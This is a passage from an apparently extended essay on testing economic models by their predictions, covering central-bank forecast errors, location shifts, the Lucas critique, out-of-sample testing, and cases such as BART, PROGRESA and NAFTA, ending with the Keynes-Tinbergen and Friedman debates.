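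Wrong assumptions explain much less of what happened after the peak. For forecasts made since August 2021, inflation two years ahead was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than forecast, and wage growth nearly 3 percentage points higher. Staff reran these forecasts with the models in use when each was made, replacing the assumed conditioning paths with what actually happened, and the errors hardly shrank. For forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022, energy prices later fell by more than the Bank had assumed, which should have made inflation lower than forecast.

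The Bank's main explanation is "second-round effects", in which higher prices lead workers to expect more inflation and win higher wages, and firms then raise prices again. In a model by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, applied to the UK, this effect was nearly 1 point in late 2023. Lasting changes in how workers bargain or firms set prices may account for some of the rest, but the Bank has not settled how much. Its committee had also been using its judgement to adjust the forecasts for persistent inflation. These adjustments reduced the errors on average, so the models alone would have done worse than the published forecasts.

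These later errors are better evidence against the Bank's models than the much larger error at the peak, because they kept the same sign, remained in the rerun, and occurred together with errors in wages. By contrast, the rerun explains most of the two-year GDP errors.

When a forecast cannot be rerun, the signs of its errors are a rough guide to their cause. Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026), in *Learning from misses*, note that an unexpected change in demand pushes growth and inflation in the same direction, while a supply shock such as an energy shortage pushes them in opposite directions. In the ECB's one-year-ahead forecasts since 2000, excluding 2020, they count about 55 supply-type episodes and 45 demand-type ones. Random signs would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time, so the totals are weak evidence of which type is more common.

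The signs of the forecast errors also don't show whether a shock or a faulty coefficient caused them. Since 2023, euro-area growth and inflation have both tended to fall below forecasts, a pattern that counts as weak demand under the sign rule. Bobasu and Pierluigi suggest that inflation may also have become more sensitive to spare capacity, which would be a change in the economy that the models had missed.

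### A true model that fails

After a location shift, as the previous section showed, a no-change forecast can beat an AR equation. This can happen even when the equation was exactly true before the shift. Suppose inflation has followed

π(t) = 1 + 0.5 × π(t−1) + u(t)

which gives it a mean of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2%. Then the mean rises to 5%. The coefficient is still 0.5, so the constant must now be 2.5. The table shows what happens if inflation starts at 2% and there are no further surprises.

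| Year after the shift | Inflation | Old model's forecast | Error | No-change forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 | +1.50 | 2.00 | +1.50 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.75 | +1.50 | 3.50 | +0.75 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 3.13 | +1.50 | 4.25 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 4.81 | 3.31 | +1.50 | 4.63 | +0.19 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 3.50 | +1.50 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

With inflation at 5%, the model that was true before the shift forecasts 3.5% every year, 1.5 points too low, because it is built to predict a return towards the old mean. The no-change rule misses by as much in the first year, because nobody foresaw the shift, but its errors then shrink towards zero.

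The no-change rule is less accurate than the true model in stable periods. If the surprises have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true model's RMSE before the shift is 1.00 and the rule's is 1.15. Once inflation has settled at the new mean, the same model, now outdated, has an RMSE of 1.80, while the rule's is still 1.15. The winner of a forecasting contest between them therefore depends mostly on whether the mean shifted during the contest.

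Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, derive this result in general and argue that location shifts are the main cause of systematic forecast failure. Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, list nine possible sources of forecast error, including omitted variables, badly estimated coefficients and faulty data. They find that most of these make forecasts less precise but not consistently wrong in one direction, unless they have the same effect as a shift in the mean.

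Other changes in the economy barely affect forecasts. If the mean stays at 2% but the coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the old model's forecasts remain right on average, and its RMSE rises by only about 5%. But a central bank using the model to estimate how much of a 1-point rise in inflation will remain next year would get 0.5 points instead of the correct 0.2. For this reason Hendry and Clements warn that policy advice can suffer most from the changes that harm forecasts least.

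The demand for money in Britain in the 1980s is a real case of a location shift. According to Hendry and Mizon, after a change in the law in 1984, the interest paid on current accounts rose within about six quarters from zero to near the market rate of about 12%. People moved large sums into these accounts. Economists had modelled the demand for money as falling when market interest rates rose, because money in a current account earned nothing, and their models then failed badly for years. When they instead used the difference between the market rate and the rate on current accounts, the models forecast well again with the same coefficients as before. The models had failed because of the auxiliary assumption that current accounts pay no interest, and the theory that people hold less money when holding it costs them more was sound.

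The unchanged coefficients make this defence convincing. Anyone can say after a failure that something shifted, but here economists could identify the shift, measure it and show that the rest of the model still worked.

### Relationships that change with policy

Robert Lucas's critique of 1976, mentioned in the first section, concerns a shift that policymakers cause themselves. Suppose unemployment depends on how far inflation differs from what people expected:

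unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For many years inflation varies unpredictably around 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist fits a line to the data and finds that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The line fits well and forecasts well. A government then relies on it and raises inflation to 6%, hoping to reduce unemployment to 3%. This works until people come to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5%, which is 2 points higher than the line predicts.

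A good forecasting record under the old policy could not have revealed the problem, because the line was accurate as long as nobody tried to exploit it. The first equation still holds despite the failure. Lucas concluded that comparing policies requires models built from features of the economy that do not change with policy, such as people's preferences.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. Hendry and Mizon cite a 1995 study by Neil Ericsson and John Irons that found little evidence of the effect in real data. Hendry and Mizon suggest that people may form their expectations with simple rules that adapt to recent inflation and do not depend on the policy in force. Alternatively, the coefficients may change in ways that are hard to detect from forecasts, like the fall from 0.5 to 0.2 above. Only the first explanation should reassure a policymaker, because under the second the critique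 could be correct and important even though there is no sign of it in forecasting records.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also prompt the action that makes it wrong. Suppose a central bank has a 2% inflation target, and inflation will be 4% next year if the bank does nothing. For each point by which the published forecast exceeds the target, the bank tightens policy enough to lower inflation by 1 point. If its staff publish a forecast of 4%, the bank lowers inflation by 2 points, to 2%. The forecast was 2 points too high, but it led the bank to tighten by exactly the right amount.

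In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster who understands how people react to a forecast can, under fairly general conditions, still publish one that comes true. In this example that forecast is 3%, because the bank responds by lowering inflation by 1 point, to 3%. But this accurate forecast leaves inflation above the target, so the inaccurate one was more useful.

To score such a forecast fairly, an evaluator has to treat the interest rate as a conditioning assumption and rerun the model with the actual rate. The rerun also shows whether the wrong rate assumption excuses the forecast error. In August 2021 financial markets expected the Bank of England to raise its interest rate by 0.45 percentage points, but it raised the rate by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. The Bank's inflation forecasts were too low, and they would have missed by more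 if these increases had not lowered inflation. The excuse has more force for GDP, because higher interest rates are one reason growth in 2022 and 2023 was weaker than the August 2021 forecast.

### A sixteen-year forecast of unemployment

A successful forecast may also support a theory less than it seems to. Carruth, Hooker and Oswald (1998), in *Unemployment Equilibria and Input Prices*, tried to explain US unemployment using only the real price of oil and the real interest rate. They used a version of efficiency-wage theory, in which firms pay more than they need to because workers who fear losing a good job work harder. When oil or borrowing becomes more expensive, firms can afford to pay less. But they can cut pay without losing effort only if unemployment is high enough for workers to fear dismissal anyway, so unemployment rises. Carruth and colleagues reported that their equations forecast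 unemployment well many years beyond the data used to estimate them. One forecast covered about sixteen years, and they took its success as support for the theory.

*Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance* (2005), by Michael Clements and David Hendry, uses this case to argue against treating such forecasts as the "gold standard" for judging models. Other theories make the same prediction. Expensive oil leaves households with less to spend on other things, and high interest rates discourage investment, so an ordinary Keynesian model would also link both to unemployment. The forecast supports linking unemployment to oil prices and interest rates, but it does not show that workers' fear of dismissal causes the link.

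The length of the forecast also makes it look more demanding than it was. Carruth and colleagues could supply the actual oil prices and interest rates, so the equation did not have to predict them. If a model relies mainly on past unemployment, it soon has only its own earlier forecasts to use, and its path flattens towards the average even if the model is true. A model that gives most weight to oil prices and interest rates still has correct data for all sixteen years. Hendry and Mizon cite earlier work showing that economists who choose models by this kind of simulation tend to exaggerate the influence of the variables they supply from outside. The sixteen years contain 64 quarterly unemployment rates, but these follow only a few long swings and so provide few independent tests.

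Hendry and Clements conclude that producing the best forecasts does not qualify a model for use in policy, and that forecast failure alone does not disqualify it. The no-change rule illustrates the first point, since it can be the most accurate entry in a forecasting contest but contains no interest rate for a central bank to change. The British money-demand models illustrate the second.

However, they go too far when they write that a failure merely shows that "something has changed" and has no logical implications for the model. That is true of a single failure considered alone. But a model based on the wrong causes of inflation will also fail eventually, and its defenders can always say that something has changed. If they cannot identify what changed, or if the model's coefficients change when they allow for it, the failure counts against the model.

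### Holding back data or using all of it

A backtest compares two models only on the data held back. Diebold argues that this wastes data when the aim is to decide which model is closer to the truth, because the best available methods for comparing models use the whole sample.

Testing on fewer observations makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a variable affects inflation, and that with 100 observations its estimated coefficient would on average be three standard errors from zero. A test at the 5% level would then detect the effect about 85% of the time. With only 40 of those observations, the coefficient would on average be 1.9 standard errors from zero, and the test would detect the effect about 48% of the time.

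Economists hold data back because a model with more coefficients always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well. Diebold's answer is to use all the data and penalise each extra coefficient. Two common measures multiply the average squared error by a factor that depends on the number of coefficients k and the number of observations T:

AIC = e^(2k/T) × average squared error

SIC = T^(k/T) × average squared error

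The model with the lower value is better on each measure. Suppose a model with 3 coefficients has an average squared error of 1.00 over 100 observations, and a larger one with 10 coefficients has 0.90. The AIC is 1.06 for the small model and 1.10 for the large one, and the SIC is 1.15 and 1.43. The small model is better on both measures, even though the large one fits better. For the large model to have the lower value, its average squared error would have to be below 0.87 on the AIC or 0.72 on the SIC.

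Diebold still thinks simulated forecasts are useful for showing when and why a model did well, for instance in recessions but not in booms.

In *Comment*, a 2015 reply, Hansen and Timmermann defend held-back data as protection against researchers who try many models and report the best. They simulated 50 observations of a variable that none of the available explanatory variables affects, then tried every model that uses four of those explanatory variables. They counted a model as a success if it beat the true model, which uses none of them, by a margin that a single model chosen in advance would reach 5% of the time on the data used to fit it. With 25 variables to choose from, the best model succeeded more than 70% of the time on the fitted data. On new data, a researcher would have to search through 4,845 models to have even a 5% chance of success.

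Useless coefficients improve the fit to old data but worsen forecasts of new data. If the noise has a variance of 1, four useless coefficients reduce the total squared error by an average of 4 in the data used to fit them and increase it by an average of 4 in new data. The gap of 8 is twice the number of coefficients, which is the 2k term in the AIC.

Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge limits to this protection. A researcher who can choose where to split the sample can more than quadruple a 5% error rate. The protection is also weaker if the test compensates larger models for their estimation error, as Clark and West's does. They quote Diebold's concession, in the published version of his paper, that held-back data may be harder to "trick" through data mining than full-sample methods are.

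The two sides mostly have different needs in mind. An economist who has a short list of models and intends to report them all should follow Diebold and use all the data. Readers of a published paper usually do not know how many models the researcher discarded, so they have good reason to ask for a test on data that was not used in the search. Full-sample methods also work poorly if the economy changed partway through the sample, because they average over two different periods.

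### Errors that located a fault

The defence that something changed also weakens as errors of the same sign accumulate. In the example of the shift from 2% to 5%, the old model's errors average 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1. After four years, a test of whether the average error is zero has about an 85% chance of detecting the problem. Nobody could have foreseen the shift, but a forecaster who still uses the old constant in the tenth year has ignored good evidence.

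A pattern in forecast errors sometimes shows which part of a model is wrong. In 2010 many European governments announced large spending cuts and tax rises. Forecasters expected these to reduce growth. The size of the reduction depends on the fiscal multiplier, which is the ratio of the change in output to the change in spending or taxes that caused it. With a multiplier of 0.5, cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce output by 0.5%.

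Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested whether the IMF's forecasters had the multiplier right. For 26 European economies, they compared the error in the IMF's growth forecast for 2010–11 with the fiscal tightening that the IMF expected at the time:

growth forecast error = α + β × expected fiscal tightening + ε

If the forecasters had used the right multiplier, β would be zero, because they had already allowed for the planned tightening. Blanchard and Leigh estimated it at −1.1, with a standard error of about 0.26. For each extra 1% of GDP of planned tightening, output was about 1% lower than forecast, which suggests that the multiplier implicit in the forecasts was too low by about 1.

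The design deals with several of the auxiliary assumptions at once. A recession that reduced growth equally everywhere would change α but not β. The result also held when Blanchard and Leigh controlled for other possible reasons why growth fell short of forecasts in countries with large cuts, such as weak banks, high household debt and large budget deficits. They found no such relationship in forecasts from 1997 to 2008. That fits their explanation that cuts do more damage when interest rates are near zero, because central banks cannot offset them, and when many households can spend only what they currently earn.

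Critics have questioned how general the result is. Without Greece and Germany, which had the largest policy changes, β shrinks to −0.78 but is still statistically significant. An article on VoxEU reports OECD research suggesting that the result depends on including Greece. CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, updated the estimates and found no evidence from this method that multipliers were still higher than before the crisis. Blanchard and Leigh had already found a weaker relationship in forecasts for 2011–12 and 2012–13, with β typically between −0.3 and −0.5. Forecasters may have learned from their errors by then, or the multiplier may have fallen, but the estimates cannot show which.

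The evidence is therefore fairly good for the early years of the crisis and much weaker for later years. Blanchard and Leigh also caution that a large short-run multiplier does not mean governments should never cut spending, since other considerations matter too. Their result is still far more useful than a general verdict that the IMF's forecasts were poor, because it shows which relationship was wrong, in which direction and under what conditions.

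The same method produced the previous section's finding that the Bank of England may have underestimated the effect of low unemployment on inflation. With the same caveats, it also suggests that the Bank underestimated how much higher wages raise prices two to three years later, which would help explain why inflation stayed high after 2022.

### A procedure for assigning blame

An evaluator can take the possible causes in order, starting with those that are easiest to check.

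1. Check the outcome. Compare the forecast with the data vintage chosen in advance, and find out whether statisticians have revised the starting figures or changed the definition.
2. Compare the error with the margin of error that the forecaster stated. If it is an ordinary size and earlier errors show no pattern, there may be nothing to explain.
3. Rerun the saved model with the actual conditioning paths, including the actual interest rate. Then rerun it without the forecaster's add factors, to separate the model's error from the effect of judgement.
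4. Look for large events that the model could not have included, and estimate their effect from evidence other than the error itself.
5. Look for a location shift. If the remaining errors all have the same sign, allow for a new mean or a better measure of the variable that changed, and check whether the other coefficients stay the same.
6. See whether anything known at the time of the forecast predicts the remaining errors, across several variables or countries if possible. A relationship like the one Blanchard and Leigh found shows which coefficient to change.
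7. Test the corrected model on outcomes that nobody used to correct it.

Forecasts that came true need the same checks, particularly the rerun, because two large errors may have cancelled out.

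## Testing models by predictions other than forecasts

A forecast of next year's inflation depends on everything that will affect prices, including events that nobody can foresee. Economists can also give a model a narrower task, such as predicting the effect of a new railway or a tariff cut. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, divide what happens after a policy change into two parts:

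observed change = effect of the policy + effect of all other shocks

A forecaster has to get the total right, while a government deciding whether to adopt the policy mainly needs the first part. Statistics record only the total, so a tester has to find a way to separate the two parts.

Such tests vary in how hard they are to pass. Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. Almost any theory of travel implies that a faster train will attract more passengers, so a model gains little credit for predicting it. A prediction that 6% of commuters will take the train is a harder test because it could easily be wrong in either direction.

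The table sets out three well-known cases.

| Case | Prediction | When economists made it | Outcome | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART railway, San Francisco | 12.3% of work trips (6.3% after an adjustment) | By 1977, after the railway opened | 6.8% (6.2% on the adjusted basis) | 15% (official forecast) |
| School subsidy, Mexico | Attendance of girls aged 12–15 rises by 10.1 points | By 2002, after the 1998 outcome | Rise of 7.9 to 10.3 points | No effect |
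| North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | Export growth in each industry | From 1992, before the agreement took effect in 1994 | Almost unrelated to the prediction | Most growth in industries with many little-traded products (proposed later) |

### San Francisco's railway

While the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was being built, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to predict how many people would use it. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that his team forecast 6.3% of work trips and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%.

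The model gives each way of travelling a score V, based on its time and cost and on the traveller's circumstances. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(V(i)) ÷ [exp(V(1)) + … + exp(V(n))]

The team estimated the coefficients from 771 workers surveyed before BART was available. Each extra minute of walking lowered an option's V by 0.069, so ten extra minutes roughly halved the odds of choosing it over another. To predict BART use, the team gave BART its own travel times and costs and otherwise treated it much like a bus.

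Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, gives the detailed results, as percentages of work trips.

| Way of travelling | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, adjusted | Actual, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| All BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

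The famous figures were adjusted. The model predicted twelve times too many people walking to BART, so Train removed that option from the calculation, along with the four people in the sample who had chosen it. Removing an option from this kind of model raises the predicted shares of all the others, so the predicted share of people driving to BART rose from 3.9% to 5.3%.

Train made the adjustment because a model fitted to data from after BART opened indicated that walking to BART had some unmeasured drawback that walking to a bus did not. But this evidence came from the outcome being predicted. Train also found that the data understated the walks to bus stops, and he called his conclusions tentative.

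The unadjusted test was fairly severe. With about 635 people in the sample, the actual share has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and the prediction missed by 5.5 points. The adjusted comparison was a much less severe test because Train removed the largest error first. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

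Train calculated these predictions after BART had opened, using 1975 data on travellers and the transport network, so they were not an advance forecast. McFadden may have made one earlier. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), he projected before the opening that BART would have half the riders that BART itself predicted.

The official forecast was also a weak benchmark for the model. According to Transfers Magazine (2019), a 1989 study by Don Pickrell of ten federally funded American rail projects found an average gap of 65% between forecast and actual ridership. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted vs Actual Impacts of CIG Projects 2020* (2021) calls the early forecasting methods "generally unreliable". A sceptic who halved the official figure would have predicted 7.5%, much closer to the actual figure than the model's unadjusted 12.3%.

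### Mexico's school subsidy

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. Payments averaged about a quarter of family income. To measure the effect, officials randomly chose which of 506 villages would receive the programme first. Families in 320 villages received payments from autumn 1998, and the other 186 served as a control group.

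Todd and Wolpin (2002), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the result of the subsidy experiment with a model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted the model only to families who had received no subsidy, namely those in the control group and those in the other villages before payments began.

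They could still predict the effect of a subsidy because children's wages varied. Suppose a family has income y and a child who could earn w. With a subsidy s, the family has y + s if the child attends school and y + w if the child works. An unsubsidised family with income y + s and a child wage of w − s faces the same choice. Families whose children could earn less therefore show how others would respond to a subsidy.

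For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted attendance rates within 1 percentage point of the actual rates of about 75%. The predicted effect of the subsidy on girls' attendance, 10.1 points, was within the range of the experimental estimates, which varied with how Todd and Wolpin calculated them. The model predicted a similar effect for boys, but the experimental effect was smaller and in most comparisons not significantly different from zero. The model overpredicted attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished primary school but were behind for their age.

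Random assignment makes this a much better test than most, because a bad harvest or a change in school quality would affect both groups of villages alike on average and could not easily be mistaken for an effect of the subsidy. A model in which parents ignored money would have been wrong about the effect on girls by 8 to 10 points. But the test could not distinguish between models whose predictions were closer together. The subsidised group contained only 223 girls of this age, so its attendance rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between the groups is even less certain. A model that predicted an effect of 5 or 15 points might well have passed too.

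The outcome data already existed when Todd and Wolpin built the model, so the test also depended on their not adjusting the model to fit those data. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, add to Diebold's case against holding data back by showing that, from a Bayesian perspective, doing so is not the best use of the data.

The success also covers only the first year of payments. Todd and Wolpin used the model to estimate that a permanent subsidy would add about half a year to the average child's schooling. But when they simulated families' choices from marriage onwards, the model underpredicted attendance at ages 12 to 15 by 6 to 10 points, even without a subsidy. The long-run estimate therefore has much weaker support than the short-run one.

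### Trade models and NAFTA

Before NAFTA, economists used applied general equilibrium models to predict which industries would gain from free trade between the United States, Canada and Mexico. These models represent households, firms and trade in many industries at once. The modeller chooses coefficients that reproduce one year's data, then removes the tariffs and calculates the new pattern of trade.

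*An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) found that three prominent models had "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's effect on trade and had failed to predict much of the difference between industries. *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact* (Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl, 2013) compared the predictions of one of these, the Brown–Deardorff–Stern model, with actual export growth between 1989 and 2009. For Canadian exports to the United States, the correlation was −0.28, so industries with higher predicted growth tended to grow less than others. Across all six trade flows between the three NAFTA countries, the slope of a line fitted to actual and predicted growth was 0.17 instead of the ideal 1.

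Kehoe and his co-authors proposed a much simpler rule. They ranked products by how much of each a country exported to its partner, starting with the smallest, and labelled those that made up the first 10% of trade "least traded". They then predicted that exports would grow most in industries where such products had the largest share:

growth = α + β × share of least-traded products

For US exports to Canada, the best fit was α = −28 and β = 114, with growth measured in per cent relative to US GDP. An industry with no least-traded products would shrink by 28%, and one with only those products would grow by 86%. The correlation with actual growth was 0.53. But Kehoe and his co-authors proposed this rule when they already knew how trade had changed, whereas the model's predictions were made in advance.

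Later agreements provide a fairer comparison. In *Quantitative Trade Models*, Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) applied a standard model to eight trade flows under four agreements from the 2000s. The correlation between predicted and actual growth averaged zero for the model and 0.49 for the rule, which did better in all eight. They made these predictions after the outcomes were known and left out two unusual industries, but they took the idea behind the rule from earlier research. The 2013 paper also included predictions for trade between the United States and Korea, made a year after their agreement took effect. Anyone can test the rule on later trade data that its inventors had not seen.

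### Separating a policy from other shocks

Adão and colleagues object that comparisons like these mix the effect of tariffs with everything else that changed North American trade in those twenty years. Even a model that was right about tariffs could therefore have failed. In their simulations, the correlation between a model's predictions and the data could rise as its errors about the effect of tariffs on welfare grew.

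Suppose a government puts a tariff on half of its imported products, chosen at random, and a model predicts that their prices will rise by 8% and other import prices will not change. If prices actually rise by 11% for the products with the tariff and 3% for the others, the model is 3 points too low for every product but right about the 8-point difference between the groups. If prices instead rise by 5% and 3%, the errors are again 3 points for every product, so the RMSE is the same. But the difference between the groups is now only 2 points, so the model's estimate of the tariff's effect is four times too large.

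Adão and colleagues therefore test whether the model's errors are related to the tariff changes, much as Blanchard and Leigh compared growth forecast errors with planned fiscal tightening. The method works only if the tariffs were unrelated to other shocks. Adão and colleagues applied the test to a model of the US–China trade war that began in 2018. It did not reject the model's predictions for the prices and tariff revenues that determine the effect on American welfare, but it did reject the predictions for some outcomes. It also rejected some alternative versions of the model, so it can detect at least some errors.

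NAFTA's record is therefore weak evidence about the effect of tariffs, but strong evidence that governments could not use the models to predict which industries would grow. Other shocks do not fully explain the models' failure, since the simple rule captured a pattern that the models missed. The rule's success does not prove that tariff cuts caused the pattern, because trade in little-traded products also grows quickly in other periods of economic growth.

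### Indirect inference

There is no experiment like Mexico's for testing most models of a whole economy. Economists can instead test them by indirect inference, which checks whether data simulated from a model behave like real past data.

Suppose an AR equation fitted to actual inflation has a coefficient of 0.6. The economist uses the structural model to simulate 1,000 histories of the same length, each with different random shocks, and fits the same AR equation to every one. If 95% of the simulated coefficients lie between 0.1 and 0.4, then inflation in the model is much less persistent than in reality, and the test rejects the model. In practice economists compare several features at once, often the coefficients of a vector autoregression, and allow for how much these vary together across the simulations.

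Patrick Minford, who helped develop the method, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How to measure the quality of macroeconomic models* that the method is far more powerful than testing forecasts. He and two colleagues assumed that a widely used DSGE model was exactly true and generated artificial data from it. They then made the model progressively false by raising and lowering its coefficients by a given percentage. The table shows how often each test rejected the altered model, using growth, inflation and interest rates together.

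| Change in coefficients | Indirect inference | Forecasts 4 quarters ahead | Forecasts 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true model) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 52% | 9% | 5% |
| 5% | 87% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | 100% | 36% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

These rates measure severity. A model with coefficients 5% wrong passes the four-quarter forecasting test 85% of the time, nearly as often as the true model's 95%, so a pass hardly distinguishes them. The false model passes indirect inference only 13% of the time, and a pass there raises the odds in favour of the true model about sevenfold. Minford attributes the false model's success at forecasting to the larger unexplained errors it leaves in past data, which partly compensate for its faults when projected forward. In this experiment, a model with coefficients 7% wrong was as accurate as a vector autoregression at forecasting four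 quarters ahead.

The experiment has limits, some of which Minford acknowledges. It used one model and made it false only by changing its coefficients, so it does not show how often the test would catch a model that leaves out something important, such as banks. A test this sensitive may also reject useful models, since coefficients that are 3% wrong could be good enough for many policy decisions.

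A more basic objection is that the tester chooses which features to compare. Consider two AR equations for inflation, one with a coefficient of 0.6 and surprises of 1 point, the other with a coefficient of 0.3 and surprises of 1.19 points. Both give inflation a standard deviation of 1.25 points, so a test that compares only standard deviations cannot distinguish them. But two years after inflation jumps by 3 points, 1.1 points of the increase remain in the first and only 0.3 in the second, a difference that matters a great deal to a central bank. A tester can therefore help a model pass by leaving out persistence, or make it fail by adding features until one does not match.

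Adão and colleagues reasonably suggest testing the features on which the answer to the policy question depends. The tester should also name those features in advance. Even then, the model's builders have already seen the data, as with backtests.

### How typical the successes are

BART is famous because the adjusted figures matched so well, which makes it a poor guide to how often such predictions succeed. NAFTA is less open to the suspicion that it was picked for its result, because Kehoe and his co-authors chose it for its size and importance. The same type of model has also done well elsewhere. Kehoe and colleagues report that a 1988 prediction of the effects of a Spanish tax reform performed well overall when economists checked it in 1995.

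Earlier tests of models of individual choice had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin describe one in which a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire in 1982. A structural model fitted to earlier data predicted the response better than a purely statistical one. In another test, on men's choice of occupation, a structural model forecast white-collar employment better than a statistical one, but blue-collar employment worse. Estimating a success rate would require a list of all such tests, including unpublished ones.

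### From one decision to a whole economy

A model of commuters or parents can take most of the economy as given. In Todd and Wolpin's model, for example, child wages do not depend on how many children attend school. If a national subsidy took many children out of work, employers might offer higher wages to those who remained, and some families would then send their children back to work. A model of the whole economy has to include such reactions, along with changes in prices, interest rates and expectations, and correctly predicting one group's choices does not test any of these.

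It also does not confirm the general assumption, shared by many macroeconomic models, that people choose what is best for them. McFadden suggests that forecasts that assume self-interest are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from acting clearly against their interests, even if they never calculate the best choice. Such rules might work well for a daily journey, but less well for a rare decision such as how much to save for retirement.

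The nearest equivalent for a whole economy is to estimate how it responded to a particular shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, and check whether the model responds in the same way. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans made a well-known comparison in 2005, but they had chosen several of the model's coefficients to match the estimated response, so the close fit was not an independent test. A more severe test would be to fit the model to the response to one kind of shock and then use it to predict the response to another.

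## Whether prediction is the right test of an economic theory

The tests described so far assume that an economic theory should predict something, such as next year's inflation or the number of passengers on a new railway. Economists and philosophers have disputed that assumption since the first econometric models appeared. Some doubt that the economy is stable enough for estimated equations to predict it, and others think there are other reasons to trust a theory.

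### Keynes and Tinbergen

In 1939 the League of Nations published a book in which Jan Tinbergen tried to explain changes in investment by regressing investment on profits, interest rates and prices. John Maynard Keynes (1939) reviewed it in the *Economic Journal* under the title *Official Papers*. He praised the book's candour but called it "a nightmare to live with".

He objected that the method works only if the economist already has a complete list of the important causes. Suppose that investment really follows

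investment = 1 × profits + 2 × confidence

with everything measured from its average. Nobody measures confidence, but for thirty years it has risen by half a point whenever profits rose by a point. A regression on profits alone will then give a coefficient of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The equation fits well and forecasts well until the link between profits and confidence breaks. If profits then rise by 3 points and confidence stays flat, investment rises by 3 points and the equation forecasts 6.

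Keynes thought the most important condition was that the environment stay uniform over time. He proposed splitting the data into shorter periods and estimating the coefficients separately in each, and suspected they would differ widely from decade to decade. He also pointed out that one can learn little from data about the effect of a cause that has barely changed. Tinbergen had found that interest rates had a small effect on investment, but interest rates had hardly changed during the years he studied.

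Tinbergen (1940), in *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply*, agreed that the equation must include all relevant causes. But he argued that omitting minor causes does no harm if they are unrelated to the included ones. In the example, if confidence had moved independently of profits, the regression would have given the correct coefficient of 1, with a larger unexplained part. He added that his book already contained comparisons of shorter periods.

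Tinbergen claimed only that economists can draw conclusions about the next few years if they have no reason to think that people's reactions have changed. Even when something does change, they can often work out which equation it affects. A new tariff alters the supply of imports, for example, but not the way households respond to prices. He was less interested in forecasting than in what he called "variation problems", such as how the economy would behave if the government invested more during slumps.

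This answer works when the change is confined to one equation, as it was with British money demand in the 1980s. It works less well for Tinbergen's own example of public investment, because firms that expect the government to spend in every slump may change their investment plans. Lucas later made this problem famous.

In his short rejoinder *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Comment*, Keynes (1940) recalled the legend of the seventy translators of the Hebrew Bible, who worked in separate rooms and produced identical texts. He asked whether seventy statisticians given the same data would also produce identical results. Albert Menkveld and a large group of colleagues have since run a similar test in finance, giving 164 research teams the same market data and hypotheses. They reported in 2024 that the teams' estimates varied considerably.

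Keynes was right that economists should check whether a relationship is stable rather than assume it, and the location shifts described earlier show how often that assumption fails. But his objection applies to each relationship separately. He accepted that the method might succeed with a narrower problem, such as how much railways spend on rolling stock, and the later tests on commuters and schoolchildren support his view.

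### Friedman's case for prediction

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Milton Friedman (1966) argued that the "only relevant test" of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. Critics had complained that economists assume firms maximise profits, when managers describe quite different ways of setting prices. Friedman thought this objection was irrelevant, and that asking managers how they decide was about as useful as asking octogenarians to explain their long lives.

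His main argument was that every theory leaves things out. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Everyone agrees that a theory can ignore eye colour but should probably include costs, and the only way to know this is to check which of them improves the predictions. Critics who ask for "more realistic" assumptions are therefore already relying on predictions to decide which kinds of realism matter.

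For Friedman, a prediction can concern any fact that the person making it does not yet know, including one in the past. If a theory implies that something happened in 1906, a search of the archives can confirm or contradict it. A theory that is useless for forecasting next year's growth could therefore still pass his test. He also made the test comparative, so a theory fails if experience contradicts its predictions more often than a rival's.

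Friedman conceded that predictions never single out one theory. If a 10p tax on a product raises its price by exactly 10p, the market could be competitive, with supply responding freely to price, or it could be a monopoly facing a demand curve of the right shape. Economists have to choose between such theories partly by how simple they are and how much else they can predict. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (2006) defends Friedman as a pragmatist who wanted many kinds of evidence and knew that no single fact refutes a theory. That is a fair reading of some passages, but his essay is influential mainly for its dismissal of assumptions.

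### Why the assumptions still matter

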